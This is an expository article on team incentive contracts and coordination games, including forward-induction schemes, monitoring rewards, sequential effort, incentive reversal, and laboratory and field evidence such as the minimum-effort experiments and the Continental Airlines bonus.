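A firm that trusts its workers should base their bonuses on both the team's result and the monitoring reports, at a total cost of about 2.29. This leaves an equilibrium in which the agents shirk. To remove it, the firm must make one agent willing to work whatever he expects the other to do, and the cheapest way is to pay him for a good report alone, regardless of the team's result. The other agent can then count on him to work and still gets a bonus that depends on both the result and the report, which brings the total to about 2.48. Removing the shirking equilibrium therefore costs the firm only 0.19 more with the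 reports, compared with 2 more (6 instead of 4) without them.

Success is evidence of effort, so a contract that ignores the team's result discards useful information. But a bonus for success also depends on the colleague, and the firm has to pay an agent who doubts his colleague for taking that risk. Camboni and Porcellacchia find that a firm should typically put some workers on contracts that reward the team's success and others on contracts that ignore it.

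The same problem arises in the substitutes team. If an agent needs both a good report and a success to earn a bonus, his effort adds 0.65 to his chance of earning it when his colleague works, but only 0.55 when his colleague shirks. The pay rule has turned substitutes into complements. A bonus of 1.54 is just enough to make him work when his colleague works, but too little when his colleague shirks. Both agents shirking is therefore also an equilibrium, which it would not be if the firm paid for success alone.

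Identical workers should also get unequal attention from their supervisors. In the complements team, raising the accuracy of the report on one agent from 0.8 to 0.9 saves the firm about 0.21 if that agent's pay depends on the report alone, but only 0.08 if the firm chooses the other agent.

Workers may try to make their own effort easier or harder to see. Workers at a trusting firm prefer to be hard to observe, because poor measurement raises their pay. A firm that worries about trust, however, gives better contracts to workers it can observe well. Each worker then has a reason to become slightly more visible than his colleagues, and workers keep doing this until the extra pay is gone. Camboni and Porcellacchia call this a transparency trap, since the workers end up no better off than under a trusting firm.

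To support the model, they cite a 2019 survey by the pay-data company Payscale, in which more than 70 percent of American firms used variable pay. Of those firms, about 90 percent paid bonuses for individual performance and only 28 percent for team performance. This pattern is consistent with a fear of low trust, but also with a wish to protect risk-averse employees from their colleagues' bad luck. The model excludes that second motive by assuming that workers do not mind risk.

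## Can messages, menus or the order of moves remove shirking at no extra cost?

A contract that removes the complements team's shirking equilibrium costs about 6 with public bonuses and 5.33 with secret ones, while the minimum-bonus contract costs 4. Some contracts close this gap by asking the agents to do something besides work, such as send a message, choose between pay schemes or report a colleague. These contracts rely on large bonuses that the principal expects never to pay. If one agent can see the other's effort before choosing his own, the total cost can fall below 4.

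### Asking the agents

The idea goes back to *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents* (Ma, 1988). Two examples in the paper show that when agents cannot see each other's effort, the best sharing rules typically leave several equilibria. Ma builds a multi-stage mechanism based on the same sharing rules. It has a single perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every choice is optimal given what the agent has seen and believes at that point, and the principal does as well as under the original rules. If the agents can see each other's effort, the principal can use another mechanism to do as well as if the principal could see effort too.

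A simpler scheme from the later literature asks each agent to forecast his own result. Suppose it is added to the earlier comparison contract, where the bonus for succeeding alone had to double from 10 to 20 to make working dominant. The scheme pays an agent 0.01 for correctly forecasting success and 0.012 for correctly forecasting failure. An agent who works succeeds with probability at least 0.65, and one who shirks succeeds with probability 0.5, so a worker does best to forecast success and a shirker to forecast failure.

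The principal then pays an agent 10.01 for succeeding alone if his colleague forecast success, and 20.01 if his colleague forecast failure. Each agent is now better off working, whatever his colleague does. When both work, both forecast success, and each agent's expected pay is about 1.01 instead of 2.

The agents gain very little by behaving as intended, and this is the weak point. An agent whose colleague shirks gains only 0.001 by working. If both shirked and admitted it, each would get about 2, compared with 0.008 if both worked. If the principal raised the larger bonus to 40, the gain from working would rise to about 1, but each agent would then get about 4 from shirking together.

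### Collaborate or monopolize

The forecasts work because each agent has his own result. When the team has only one result, the principal can instead let an agent show what he intends to do by giving something up. Yuan does this with a choice between two public messages.

In the two-agent example, effort costs 200, and the project succeeds with probability 1 if both agents work, 1/3 if one does and 1/9 if neither does. The minimum bonus is therefore 300 each. Before any work starts, agent 1 publicly chooses "collaborate" or "monopolize". After "collaborate", each agent has a bonus of 303. After "monopolize", agent 1 has a bonus of 906 and agent 2 has none, so agent 2 shirks. The table gives the agents' expected payoffs, rounded to whole numbers.

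| Agent 1's plan | Agent 2 works after "collaborate" | Agent 2 shirks after "collaborate" |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborate, then work | 103, 103 | −99, 101 |
| Collaborate, then shirk | 101, −99 | 34, 34 |
| Monopolize, then work | 102, 0 | 102, 0 |
| Monopolize, then shirk | 101, 0 | 101, 0 |

Agent 1 gets at most 101 if he collaborates and then shirks, but 102 for certain if he monopolizes and then works, so we can rule out the plan to collaborate and shirk. If agent 2 hears "collaborate", he can therefore expect agent 1 to work. Agent 2 then gets 103 by working and 101 by shirking, so he works. Agent 1 can now expect 103 from collaborating and working, compared with 102 from monopolizing, so he collaborates and both agents work.

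Agent 2 is using forward induction, which means treating a player's past choice as evidence of what he plans to do next. Agent 1 gave up a sure 102, which would make no sense if he planned to shirk.

The principal can bring the bonuses as close to 300 as it likes. If the bonus after "collaborate" is b, the monopoly option must be worth more to agent 1 than b/3, the most he could get by collaborating and shirking, but less than b − 200, his payoff when both work. Such a value exists whenever b exceeds 300. When b is 303, the limits are 101 and 103, and the bonuses total 606, compared with about 1,200 for unequal public bonuses and 900 for secret offers. In the complements team, bonuses of 2.1 after "collaborate" and 4.15 after "monopolize" have the same effect, at a total of 4.2.

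The principal has to change both figures together. If the principal raised the 303 to 310 and left the 906 unchanged, agent 1 could earn about 103 by collaborating and shirking, which is more than the monopoly option pays. The principal could then no longer infer from his message that he intends to work.

Yuan extends the scheme to larger teams by ranking the agents, which keeps simultaneous messages from clashing. Everyone except the last agent chooses a message, and if several choose "monopolize", only the highest-ranked of them gets the monopoly bonus. An agent's message therefore matters only if everyone ranked above him has chosen to collaborate. The ranking can be arbitrary, even if the agents differ, and identical agents end up with identical pay that everyone can see.

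### The price of the saving

The game still has a bad equilibrium in which both agents plan to shirk after "collaborate", so agent 1 monopolizes and works alone, and the project succeeds a third of the time. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each agent's plan is a best response from every point the game could reach. Subgame perfection allows agent 2 to treat an unexpected "collaborate" as a mistake rather than a signal.

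Yuan excludes this outcome by iteratively eliminating weakly dominated strategies, which are those for which another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Agent 2's shirking after "collaborate" is only weakly dominated, because his plan for that case makes no difference if agent 1 monopolizes. The order of elimination can change the outcome under weak dominance, but Yuan proves that it does not here. No mechanism can achieve this for a total at or below that of the minimum-bonus contract.

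If agent 1 collaborates and works, he gets 103 if agent 2 understands the signal and −99 if he does not. To give up a sure 102, agent 1 must be more than 99.5 percent confident that agent 2 will work. A principal who doubts that agents are so sure of each other can pay more so that agent 1 needs less confidence. With bonuses of 400 after "collaborate" and 1,002 after "monopolize", agent 1 needs to be only about 75 percent confident, and the total of 800 is still below the 900 for secret offers.

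The monopoly bonus must also be believable, and it grows quickly with team size. For ten agents in the complements team, it is about 1,024, although the principal expects to pay only about 20 in bonuses in total. If the project is worth 100, nobody will believe that the principal would pay 1,024 for its success.

Yuan describes a possible real-world parallel at Buffer, a social media management company that publishes its employees' pay and lets them choose between about 30 percent more equity and $10,000 more in salary. By February 2026, about 75 percent had chosen the equity. Choosing equity may signal commitment, but it may also just reflect an expectation that the company will do well. And unlike a monopolist in the model, an employee who takes the salary does not deprive colleagues of their bonuses.

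### Letting one agent divide the money

*Contracts From the Horse's Mouth* (Cavounidis and Park, 2025) uses forward induction differently. The principal promises one agent, the subcontractor, a large sum if the project succeeds, and lets him divide it among the team. Some divisions would make no sense for a subcontractor who intended to shirk, so choosing one reassures his colleagues that he will work.

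In the complements team with a budget of 4.2, suppose agent 1 offers agent 2 a bonus of 2.05 and keeps 2.15. If agent 1 then shirked, he would get at most 1.075, even if agent 2 worked, which is less than the 1.1 he could have got by keeping the whole budget and working alone. Agent 2 can therefore conclude that agent 1 will work, which makes 2.05 enough for agent 2 to work too. Agent 1 ends up with 1.15, so he prefers sharing the budget to keeping it.

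The total is close to the minimum only because of this team's particular probabilities. In the team with effort costs of 200, the same reasoning requires a budget of about 900, which is less than the 1,200 for unequal public bonuses but well above 606. Agent 1 has to give away about 600 of the budget before agent 2 can rule out that he is planning to shirk.

Subcontracting can also cost far more than unequal bonuses. Suppose a shirker in the complements team still completed his task 90 percent of the time. The subcontractor would then rather keep all the money and work alone unless the budget exceeded 100, while unequal public bonuses would cost about 21. This fits Cavounidis and Park's general result that subcontracting is cheaper when every agent is pivotal enough.

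Buffa and colleagues find that when contracts are public, the principal never benefits from having a leader set his teammates' bonuses, because everyone can already see the pay. A subcontractor can still help, because the way he divides the money reveals something about his own effort.

### A reward for reporting shirkers

Forward induction requires agents to draw fairly subtle conclusions from each other's choices. Park and Song (2025), in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, avoid this by adding a reward for catching a colleague who shirks. Each agent chooses whether to work and whether to monitor his colleague. Monitoring is costly and does not always produce proof, and the reward is payable only if the project succeeds.

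Suppose each agent in the complements team has a bonus of 2.1 and can monitor his colleague at a cost of 0.1. If the colleague shirks, monitoring produces proof half the time. Reporting that proof earns the agent another 10 if the project succeeds.

| Agent's choice | Payoff if his colleague works | Payoff if his colleague shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Work without monitoring | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| Work and monitor | 1.00 | 2.45 |
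| Shirk without monitoring | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Shirk and monitor | 0.95 | 1.68 |

An agent who monitors always does better by working too. Shirking without monitoring is never the best choice either. If the agent thinks the chance that his colleague will shirk is below 9.5 percent, he does better to work without monitoring. If he thinks it is above 2.5 percent, he does better to work and monitor. These two ranges cover every belief he could hold. Each agent can therefore conclude that the other will work, so neither has a reason to monitor. Both work, and the principal pays 4.2 in total and never pays the reward of 10 for a report. The reward has to be larger as the bonus approaches 2, but it still isn't paid.

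The reward must depend on success so that an agent who suspects his colleague has a reason to make the project succeed. If the principal paid for reports regardless of the result, both agents could shirk and report each other. Penalties for shirkers would not reduce the cost below the minimum, because nobody monitors when everyone is expected to work and an agent who shirked would not be caught.

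Park and Song assume that an agent can prove that a colleague shirked and cannot fabricate the proof. They also leave out side payments, which would be a serious problem in the example. If the agents agreed that one would shirk and the other would work and report him, they would get 3.50 between them, compared with 2.20 when both work. The shirker would give up only 0.05, which his colleague could easily repay. The principal would then pay more on average for a project that succeeds half as often.

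### Paying people to stay out

Sometimes the principal does not know whether an agent's work is needed. In *Pay to Quit*, Park and Sohn (2026) study experts who check a product before its release. Each expert is responsible for one part and privately learns whether that part has a defect. The principal can see who joins the repair effort, but not who repairs anything.

Suppose there are two experts, repairing a defective part costs 1, and the product succeeds with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 1 when neither, one or both parts are sound at the end. If the principal pays only those who join, everybody joins, including experts with nothing to repair. The principal therefore can't infer effort from who joins, and has to pay the usual bonuses of 4 and 2 to guarantee that both parts are sound.

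A pay-to-quit contract offers a slightly higher success bonus for staying out than for joining. An expert whose part is already sound stays out. So does an expert with a defective part who does not intend to repair it, because joining would mean the same work for a smaller bonus. Anyone who joins must therefore be making a repair.

The principal can now make the first-ranked expert's bonus depend on whether his colleague joins. The first expert gets about 2 if his colleague joins, since the colleague's part will then certainly be sound, and about 4 if his colleague stays out, since that part might still be defective. The second expert can rely on the first, so he always gets about 2. If each part is sound from the start with probability p, the expected total is 4 + 2p. This is 5 when p is 1/2, compared with 6 when the principal pays only those who join.

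The total rises with p, so a product with fewer defects costs more to manage. When there are few defects, experts usually stay out, and the principal cannot tell why. Unlike the two schemes based on forward induction, the contract works whatever the experts believe about each other's parts. But it saves money only if the principal can see who takes part and the experts know more than the principal about what needs doing.

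### Seeing a colleague's effort first

The principal may not need new contract clauses if it can rearrange the work so that one agent sees the other's effort before choosing his own. *Co-location and Incentives* (Winter, 2006) uses this to explain why a firm might move people from closed offices into shared rooms. The principal still sees only whether the project succeeded.

Suppose agent 1 in the complements team moves first, with bonuses of 1.4 for agent 1 and 2.1 for agent 2. If agent 2 sees agent 1 work, he gets 1.1 by working and 1.05 by shirking, so he works. If he sees agent 1 shirk, he gets 0.05 by working and about 0.53 by shirking, so he shirks. Agent 1 therefore knows that agent 2 will copy him. Agent 1 gets 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 by working and 1.4 × 1/4 = 0.35 by shirking, so both agents work in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

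Agent 1's bonus only has to exceed 4/3, because his shirking now reduces the chance of success from 1 to 1/4 instead of 1/2. Agent 2's must still exceed 2. The total is about 3.33, which is less than the minimum-bonus contract costs when the agents choose at the same time, and there is no longer a shirking equilibrium. The saving grows with the size of the team, since shirking by an agent who moves early would lead many later agents to shirk too.

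| Number of agents | Each agent sees all earlier effort | Minimum-bonus contract, simultaneous effort | Cheapest public bonuses that leave only the working equilibrium, simultaneous effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 11.61 | 20 | 2,046 |

For ten agents, the effort itself costs 10, so the agents keep only about 1.61 between them.

Winter shows that the bonuses needed to sustain effort are just as low if each agent sees only the person immediately before him, because each person's behaviour still reveals earlier shirking to the next. The bonuses also fall if agents see each other's effort only some of the time. If agent 2 sees agent 1's effort with probability q, a bonus of 4/(2 + q) is enough for agent 1 in the working equilibrium.

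That calculation assumes that agent 2 works when he sees nothing. If q is 1/2 and agent 1's bonus is only slightly above 1.6, there can also be an equilibrium in which both agents shirk, because agent 2 expects that agent 1 has shirked whenever he cannot see. To remove it, agent 1's bonus must be large enough for him to work even if agent 2 works only after seeing him do so. This takes a bonus of 4/(1 + 2q), or 2 when q is 1/2. If agent 2 can see agent 1's effort half the time, the cost of making work the only equilibrium therefore falls from 6 to 4.

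### Why substitutes give no such threat

In the substitutes team, agent 2 has more reason to work if he sees agent 1 shirk. With a bonus of 4, he would then gain 1 by working. Agent 1 can therefore shirk and still expect the project to succeed with probability 3/4, so he also needs a bonus of 4, as he did when they chose at the same time. Agent 2 cannot credibly threaten to shirk in response. At equal bonuses of 3, going first is an advantage because it selects, from the two equilibria, the one in which agent 1 shirks and agent 2 works.

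This affects who should sit together. Suppose a firm makes two products, each in two stages with one person per stage, and needs at least one product to succeed. The efforts of people working on the same product are complements, while those of people doing the same stage of different products are substitutes. If a stage succeeds with probability 0.8 when its agent works and 0.4 when he shirks, and effort costs 1, the four minimum bonuses add up to about 34.7 when nobody sees anyone else's effort. Pairing people by stage leaves this total unchanged. Pairing them by product, so that one member of each pair sees the other's effort before choosing his own, reduces it to about 28.9. Winter therefore recommends organising teams by product rather than by function.

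Li and Xiong, in *Incentives in Networked Teams* (2026), find the same divide when agents first prepare and then decide whether to continue after seeing their neighbours' preparation. Who sees whom is irrelevant with substitutes, where only the number of active agents matters, but it directly affects incentives with complements. With complements, the best network can be flat or hierarchical, depending on whether an agent's total pay rises or falls as he gains connections.

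Agents who see each other's work may also make deals without the principal's knowledge. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) considers agents who work in sequence and can collude. Limited liability restricts what the agents can promise each other, so how the principal divides the surplus between them affects what they do.

### When a higher bonus lowers effort

In the two-step complements team, agent 1 works because agent 2 would otherwise shirk. A large enough bonus for agent 2 removes this threat. Suppose the bonuses are 1.5 for agent 1 and 2.1 for agent 2, so both work. The principal then raises them to 1.9 and 4.1.

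| | Before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses (agent 1, agent 2) | 1.5, 2.1 | 1.9, 4.1 |
| Agent 2's response if agent 1 shirks | Shirks | Works |
| Agent 1's payoff from working | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Agent 1's payoff from shirking | 0.375 | 0.95 |
| Chance of success | 1 | 1/2 |

Agent 2 now works whatever he sees, so agent 1 shirks. Both agents have larger bonuses, yet agent 1 has stopped working and the chance of success has halved. Winter called this "incentive reversal" in a 2009 article of that name, and experimenters have since looked for it in the laboratory.

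Raising agent 2's bonus cannot make agent 1 shirk in this way when the agents choose at the same time, because higher bonuses then never lower the greatest or the least equilibrium. When agent 1 moves first, he influences agent 2 as well as responding to him, and a higher bonus for agent 2 reduces that influence. To get agent 1 working again while agent 2's bonus stays above 4, the principal would have to raise agent 1's bonus above 2. The total would then exceed 6, as it would if agent 2 could not see agent 1's effort.

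## What do experiments and field data show?

### Equal and unequal bonuses

In the complements team, bonuses of 4.1 and 2.1 remove the shirking equilibrium, but splitting the same total equally does not. In the substitutes team, with a budget of 8.2, equal bonuses of 4.1 make working dominant for both agents, while bonuses of 6.1 and 2.1 leave only the better-paid agent working. The theory therefore predicts that unequal pay raises effort when the agents' efforts are complements and lowers it when they are substitutes.

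Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2010), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, made this comparison in the laboratory, varying both the rewards and the production function. They found that unequal rewards can raise effort by making coordination easier, but the effect depends strongly on the production function. They concluded that equal pay for equal workers is neither necessary nor sufficient for high effort. Yildirim cites the experiment to support the view that unequal pay does not help when efforts are substitutes, because a high reward for one member discourages the others.

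Real employees may not respond this way, because they may see unequal bonuses as unfair. In the complements team, the agent with a bonus of 2.1 gains only 0.05 by working, even when he is sure that his colleague works. A little resentment at earning half as much would make him shirk. Suppose this resentment adds r to his disutility of working, which is otherwise 1. He then needs a bonus of 2(1 + r), and the two bonuses total 6 + 2r. Equal bonuses that remove the shirking equilibrium total 8, so unequal bonuses are cheaper as long as his resentment is smaller than his disutility of effort (r < 1).

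The experiment suggests that resentment does not necessarily cancel the gain from easier coordination. The evidence is weaker for firms, where colleagues compare their pay for years and can complain, bargain or leave.

### Large groups and their slowest member

The best-known evidence on coordination failure comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each round paid a player 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort.

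Each player earns $1.30 if everybody chooses 7 and $0.70 if everybody chooses 1. Every common effort level is an equilibrium, because a player who goes one step above the others loses 10 cents, and one who goes one step below saves 10 cents but loses 20. All players prefer the equilibrium at 7, so their interests do not conflict.

Nevertheless, all seven groups ended up with a lowest effort of 1. Efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72 percent of the players had reached 1. The players seem to have understood the game, because when the experimenters made effort free, 84 percent chose 7 immediately and 96 percent did so by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84 percent of the same players dropped to 1 within five rounds.

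The risk of relying on many people can explain this. An effort of 7 earns a player 60 cents more than an effort of 1 if everyone else also chooses 7, but 60 cents less if even one person chooses 1. He therefore needs to believe there is at least a 50 percent chance that everyone else will choose 7. If he has 14 colleagues who choose independently, each must have about a 95 percent chance of choosing 7, compared with 50 percent if he has only one colleague.

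Pairs did much better under the same payoffs. When the same two people played together throughout, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairings each round, efforts drifted without a clear trend. Permanent partners have a reason to set an example, since a round of wasted effort may persuade the other to follow.

How much damage one person can do also matters. In a related set of experiments that Crawford describes, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, and most groups had nine members. Players still wanted to match the others, and everyone still preferred a high common effort. With minor exceptions, each group settled within five or ten rounds at its first-round median, rather than collapsing or climbing to the top. A single cautious player cannot move the median, so the group's starting point persisted.

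The minimum game is thus a harsh test for a theory of teams. It resembles the version of O-ring production in which one shirker ruins the product. In the complements team, a shirker only halves the chance of success, and a project that tolerates some individual failures might behave more like the median game.

### Raising a bonus and cutting it again

Van Huyck and colleagues changed the cost of effort. A principal would more naturally change the bonus, which is what Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied with 58 "firms" of four students each in Barcelona and Cleveland. Each firm stayed together for 30 rounds. In every round, an employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

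200 − 5 × his own hours + B × the fewest hours anyone in the firm worked,

where B is the bonus rate. The experimenters set the rate and announced it for ten rounds at a time, and 500 points were worth one dollar or euro. The firm earned 100 + (60 − 4B) × the fewest hours, so a high bonus rate could leave it with little even if everybody worked.

For the first ten rounds, the rate was 6. At that rate, an employee who raised his effort from 0 to 10 lost 50 points if anyone else stayed at 0 and gained only 10 if everyone else did the same. By round 10, 45 of the 58 firms had at least one employee at 0, and in 26 of those all four employees were at 0. The experimenters then raised the rate in most firms to 8, 10 or 14.

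| Bonus rate | How sure an employee must be that all three colleagues will follow | Firm's profit at full effort | Average minimum hours in rounds 21–30, if the rate stayed at this level from round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83 percent | 1,540 | – |
| 8 | 63 percent | 1,220 | 28.6 |
| 10 | 50 percent | 900 | 36.5 |
| 14 | 36 percent | 260 | 22.8 |

Any increase in the bonus rate helped, but larger increases helped no more than smaller ones. Of the 38 firms with a minimum effort of 0 before the increase, 15 had all four employees at 40 hours by round 20, while 11 still had a minimum of 0. At a rate of 14, 7 of 24 such firms reached full effort, compared with 8 of 14 at the lower rates. Each average in the table covers only about ten firms, which is too few to conclude that a rate of 14 is worse than 10. But a strong effect of the bonus's size should have been visible, and there was none.

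Brandts and Cooper explain the result by treating the increase as a signal. Most employees probably understood early on that they would all be better off at 40 hours, but nobody knew when the others would move. A public announcement let them all try at the same time. After an increase, average effort rose immediately from about 8 hours to 24. Employees at firms whose rate stayed at 6 also had a pause and an announcement. Their average effort rose from 9 hours to 16 but was back at its old level by round 15, so a fresh start alone was not enough to sustain higher effort.

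Much of what followed depended on the first few responses. In all 38 firms, at least one employee raised his effort by two levels or more. The others tended to catch up if several employees did this, but if few did, those who had raised their effort tended to lower it again. Recovery was somewhat harder when the rate rose later. In firms that spent twenty rounds at a rate of 6 before the rise, just as many employees tried a higher effort, but they lowered it sooner when others did not follow.

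The experimenters later cut the rate in 19 firms that had spent ten rounds at 14. Ten of the 19 had the same minimum effort near the end of the experiment as before the cut. When the rate fell only to 10, average minimum effort rose. In ten firms the rate returned to 6. Eight of these had a minimum effort that could still fall, and it fell in four of them and held in the other four. On average, the firms that returned to 6 still did better than in their first ten rounds at that rate. A temporary bonus can therefore have a lasting effect, but a principal who removed it completely would be taking a considerable risk.

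This persistence contrasts with van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, where high effort vanished as soon as it became costly again. Those groups were about four times as large as the firms. Their earlier success was also weak evidence of what members would do when effort cost money, because they had chosen 7 when it was free. Employees in the firms, by contrast, had seen each other make costly efforts.

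After each round, employees saw all four effort levels on the screen, without names. In a companion experiment that showed employees only the firm's minimum, fewer firms recovered after a rise. A principal who cannot observe effort may therefore still gain by letting agents see one another's effort.

### Which rule for choosing an equilibrium fits?

Researchers can use these games to compare the selection rules directly, because each rule predicts a definite outcome in most of them. Agents who can settle on the equilibrium they prefer should choose the highest effort every time, while a principal who plans for the worst equilibrium should expect the lowest effort.

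In a minimum game, when everybody raises effort by one unit, the potential changes by one player's gain from the higher minimum, less the effort costs of all the players. In the game of van Huyck and colleagues with n players, this change is 20 − 10n cents, which is zero for a pair and negative for any larger group. For a four-person firm, the change is B − 20 points per hour, so the rate B would have to exceed 20 for full effort to have the highest potential, but the firm loses money on each hour of effort once the rate exceeds 15.

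| Game | Preferred equilibrium | Highest potential | Worst equilibrium | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum game, 14–16 players | 7 | 1 | 1 | 72 percent reached 1 |
| Same, but effort is free | 7 | 7 | 1 | 96 percent reached 7 |
| Same as the first, fixed pairs | 7 | No prediction | 1 | 90 percent reached 7 |
| Same as the first, changing pairs | 7 | No prediction | 1 | No clear trend |
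| Four-person firm, rate of 6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | Minimum of 0 in 45 of 58 firms |
| Same, after a rise to 8, 10 or 14 | 40 | 0 | 0 | Of 38 firms that had been at 0, 15 at full effort and 11 still at 0 |

The potential predicts behavior best among people with no useful shared history. It correctly predicts that large groups collapse and that they succeed when effort is free. Changing pairs show no trend, as one might expect from a tie in the potential. But it fails to predict the recovery of the four-person firms, because it implies that no rate the experimenters used was high enough for them to recover. The preferred equilibrium predicts the behavior of large groups poorly, and the worst equilibrium predicts too little effort for pairs and for groups whose effort is free.

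A simpler experiment also gives reason not to rely on either of the usual rules for two-player games. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports that only half of the subjects chose the strategy belonging to the equilibrium that was both better for the players and safer against a colleague equally likely to choose either action.

The static rules do not account for people learning from past rounds and trying to influence later ones. Brandts and Cooper tested three models of imperfect reasoning and learning against their data, including one with forward-looking players. None reproduced the strong response to a higher bonus. In the simulations, employees who did not raise their effort at once tended to keep lagging and lower their firms' performance, whereas real employees who were slow to respond often raised their effort a few rounds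 later.

It is therefore reasonable to plan for something close to the worst case when a team is new and fairly large and its members cannot see one another's effort. For a small team that works together repeatedly, paying to remove every bad equilibrium may be wasteful. A visible, modest rise in everybody's bonus could get the team out of a bad equilibrium for less, although 11 of 38 failing firms did not improve after such a rise.

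### Cooperation among complements and substitutes

Coordination games cannot show how complements compare with substitutes, because their efforts are always complements. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, made that comparison with 110 students at Tilburg University. The students played in 55 fixed pairs for 30 rounds, each time choosing a number between 0 and 28. Each game had a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players chose 14 and earned 27.71 points. They could have earned 41.94 each by both choosing 25.5. (For 27 of the 55 pairs the scale ran the other way, which made no significant difference.)

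The two kinds of game had the same equilibrium, the same cooperative outcome and the same limit on what a player could earn by exploiting a cooperative partner, but they differed in the direction of the best response. If one player chose one unit more, the other's best choice rose by 0.3 under complements and fell by 0.3 under substitutes.

On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is full cooperation, pairs averaged 0.45 under complements and 0.20 under substitutes. Part of this difference would arise even if some players cared only about money. If one player cooperates fully and the other chooses his best response, the second player chooses 17.4 under complements, and the pair averages about 0.65. Under substitutes he chooses 10.6, and the pair averages 0.35.

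The data fit this explanation fairly well. Eleven pairs in each kind of game reached full and stable cooperation, but they took about 7 rounds under complements and 14 under substitutes. Most of the overall difference came from the other pairs, which averaged 0.20 under complements and −0.08 under substitutes.

However, players did not simply follow their best responses. When one player raised his choice by one unit, the other raised his by an average of 0.31 in the next round under complements, close to the 0.3 that would have maximized his earnings. Under substitutes, the other player also raised his choice, by 0.14, although he would have earned more by lowering it. Potters and Suetens attribute this to reciprocity. People who respond in kind to cooperation and selfishness behave as if efforts were complements, even when the payoffs make them substitutes.

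Reciprocity could therefore create a shirking equilibrium where the payoffs alone would not. In the substitutes team with bonuses of 4.1, an agent whose colleague shirks gains 1.05 by working. If his resentment at working while his colleague shirks outweighs that gain, he shirks too, and both shirking becomes an equilibrium. This takes much stronger resentment than the slight amount that could upset the unequal contract in the complements team, so substitutes are still safer than complements against a collapse in effort.

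The cooperation in the experiment was also partly calculated, since people who cooperated only out of kindness would have had no reason to stop in the last round. Among the pairs that had reached full cooperation, average cooperation in that round fell to 0.23 under complements and −0.05 under substitutes.

A later experiment, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), found instead that choices were at first more cooperative under substitutes, which it attributes to the lower risk of cooperating. Cooperating was also less risky under substitutes in Potters and Suetens's experiment, where a player who cooperates fully with a partner who exploits him gets about 10.6 points under substitutes but only 5.9 under complements. The early advantage of substitutes in the 2021 experiment did not last, because players were more inclined to follow a partner's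 cooperative moves under complements.

Neither experiment measures how often teams get stuck in a shirking equilibrium, since the game in Potters and Suetens has only one equilibrium in each round. The experiments show how the same mix of cooperative and selfish people can produce more effort when efforts are complements.

### Higher bonuses that reduce effort

Under complements, a larger bonus for an agent who moves later can remove the threat that keeps an earlier agent working. Klor, Kube and colleagues found this incentive reversal in two experiments with teams working in sequence (*Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?*, 2014).

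Other researchers later also found that effort fell despite higher rewards. *An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games* reports this result in two experiments. In one, 182 students played 12 games each in pairs, which gave 2,184 observations. The other had 210 students in teams of three.

Envy could also explain why an early agent stops working when the later agent's bonus rises by more than his own. In the two-step complements team, the early agent's bonus rose from 1.5 to 1.9 and the later agent's from 2.1 to 4.1. The early agent might stop working because he can now count on his colleague to work anyway, or because his colleague's bonus is now about twice his own. Hiding his effort from his colleague would help to separate the two explanations, provided his own bonus were large enough to make him work in that case. Envy would still reduce his effort,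 but the loss of his colleague's threat to shirk if he shirks could not, because a colleague who can't see his effort can't make that threat.

None of these experiments offered agents secret bonuses or a choice between "collaborate" and "monopolize", so the savings from those contracts are still theoretical. They also require agents to reason through more steps than the minimum game does, and most people in that game failed to reach the outcome they all preferred.

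### Baseball players, airline staff and taxpayers

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely see effort and almost never see a principal try several contracts on identical teams. *Interactions between Workers and the Technology of Production* (Gould and Winter, 2009) follows professional baseball players, whose individual performance is unusually well recorded, from 1970 to 2003. Batters help each other to score, because a hit is worth more when teammates also hit well. Batting and pitching are closer to substitutes, since a team can win either by scoring more or by allowing fewer runs.

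A player's batting improved when his teammates batted better and worsened when his team's pitchers were better. One would expect this pattern if players respond to the value of their own effort. Peer pressure or a general wish to reciprocate would explain the first result but not the second, because batting should then improve with good pitching too.

But the study measures performance, not effort, and teammates share playing conditions as well as a technology. A stadium that favours batters would produce the same pattern, because it would raise the averages of all a team's batters and make its pitchers look worse. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the statistics adjust for such conditions. Baseball records can show the direction in which players influence each other, but not whether a team has two equilibria.

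Knez and Simester (2001) studied a group bonus used at Continental Airlines. In 1995, the airline promised all 35,000 hourly employees $65 each for every month in which it met a company-wide punctuality target. According to Brandts and Cooper, the work was complementary because a late departure occupies gates, staff and equipment that other flights need, and connecting passengers can delay further flights. Punctual work by one group is therefore worth little if another group is slow.

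Performance improved, although the direct incentive must have been tiny. If an employee's effort raised the chance of reaching the target by a full percentage point, their expected pay would have risen by only 65 cents a month. In a company of that size, one employee's influence would usually have been far smaller. The work condition from the two-agent teams can hardly explain why such a bonus changed anybody's behaviour.

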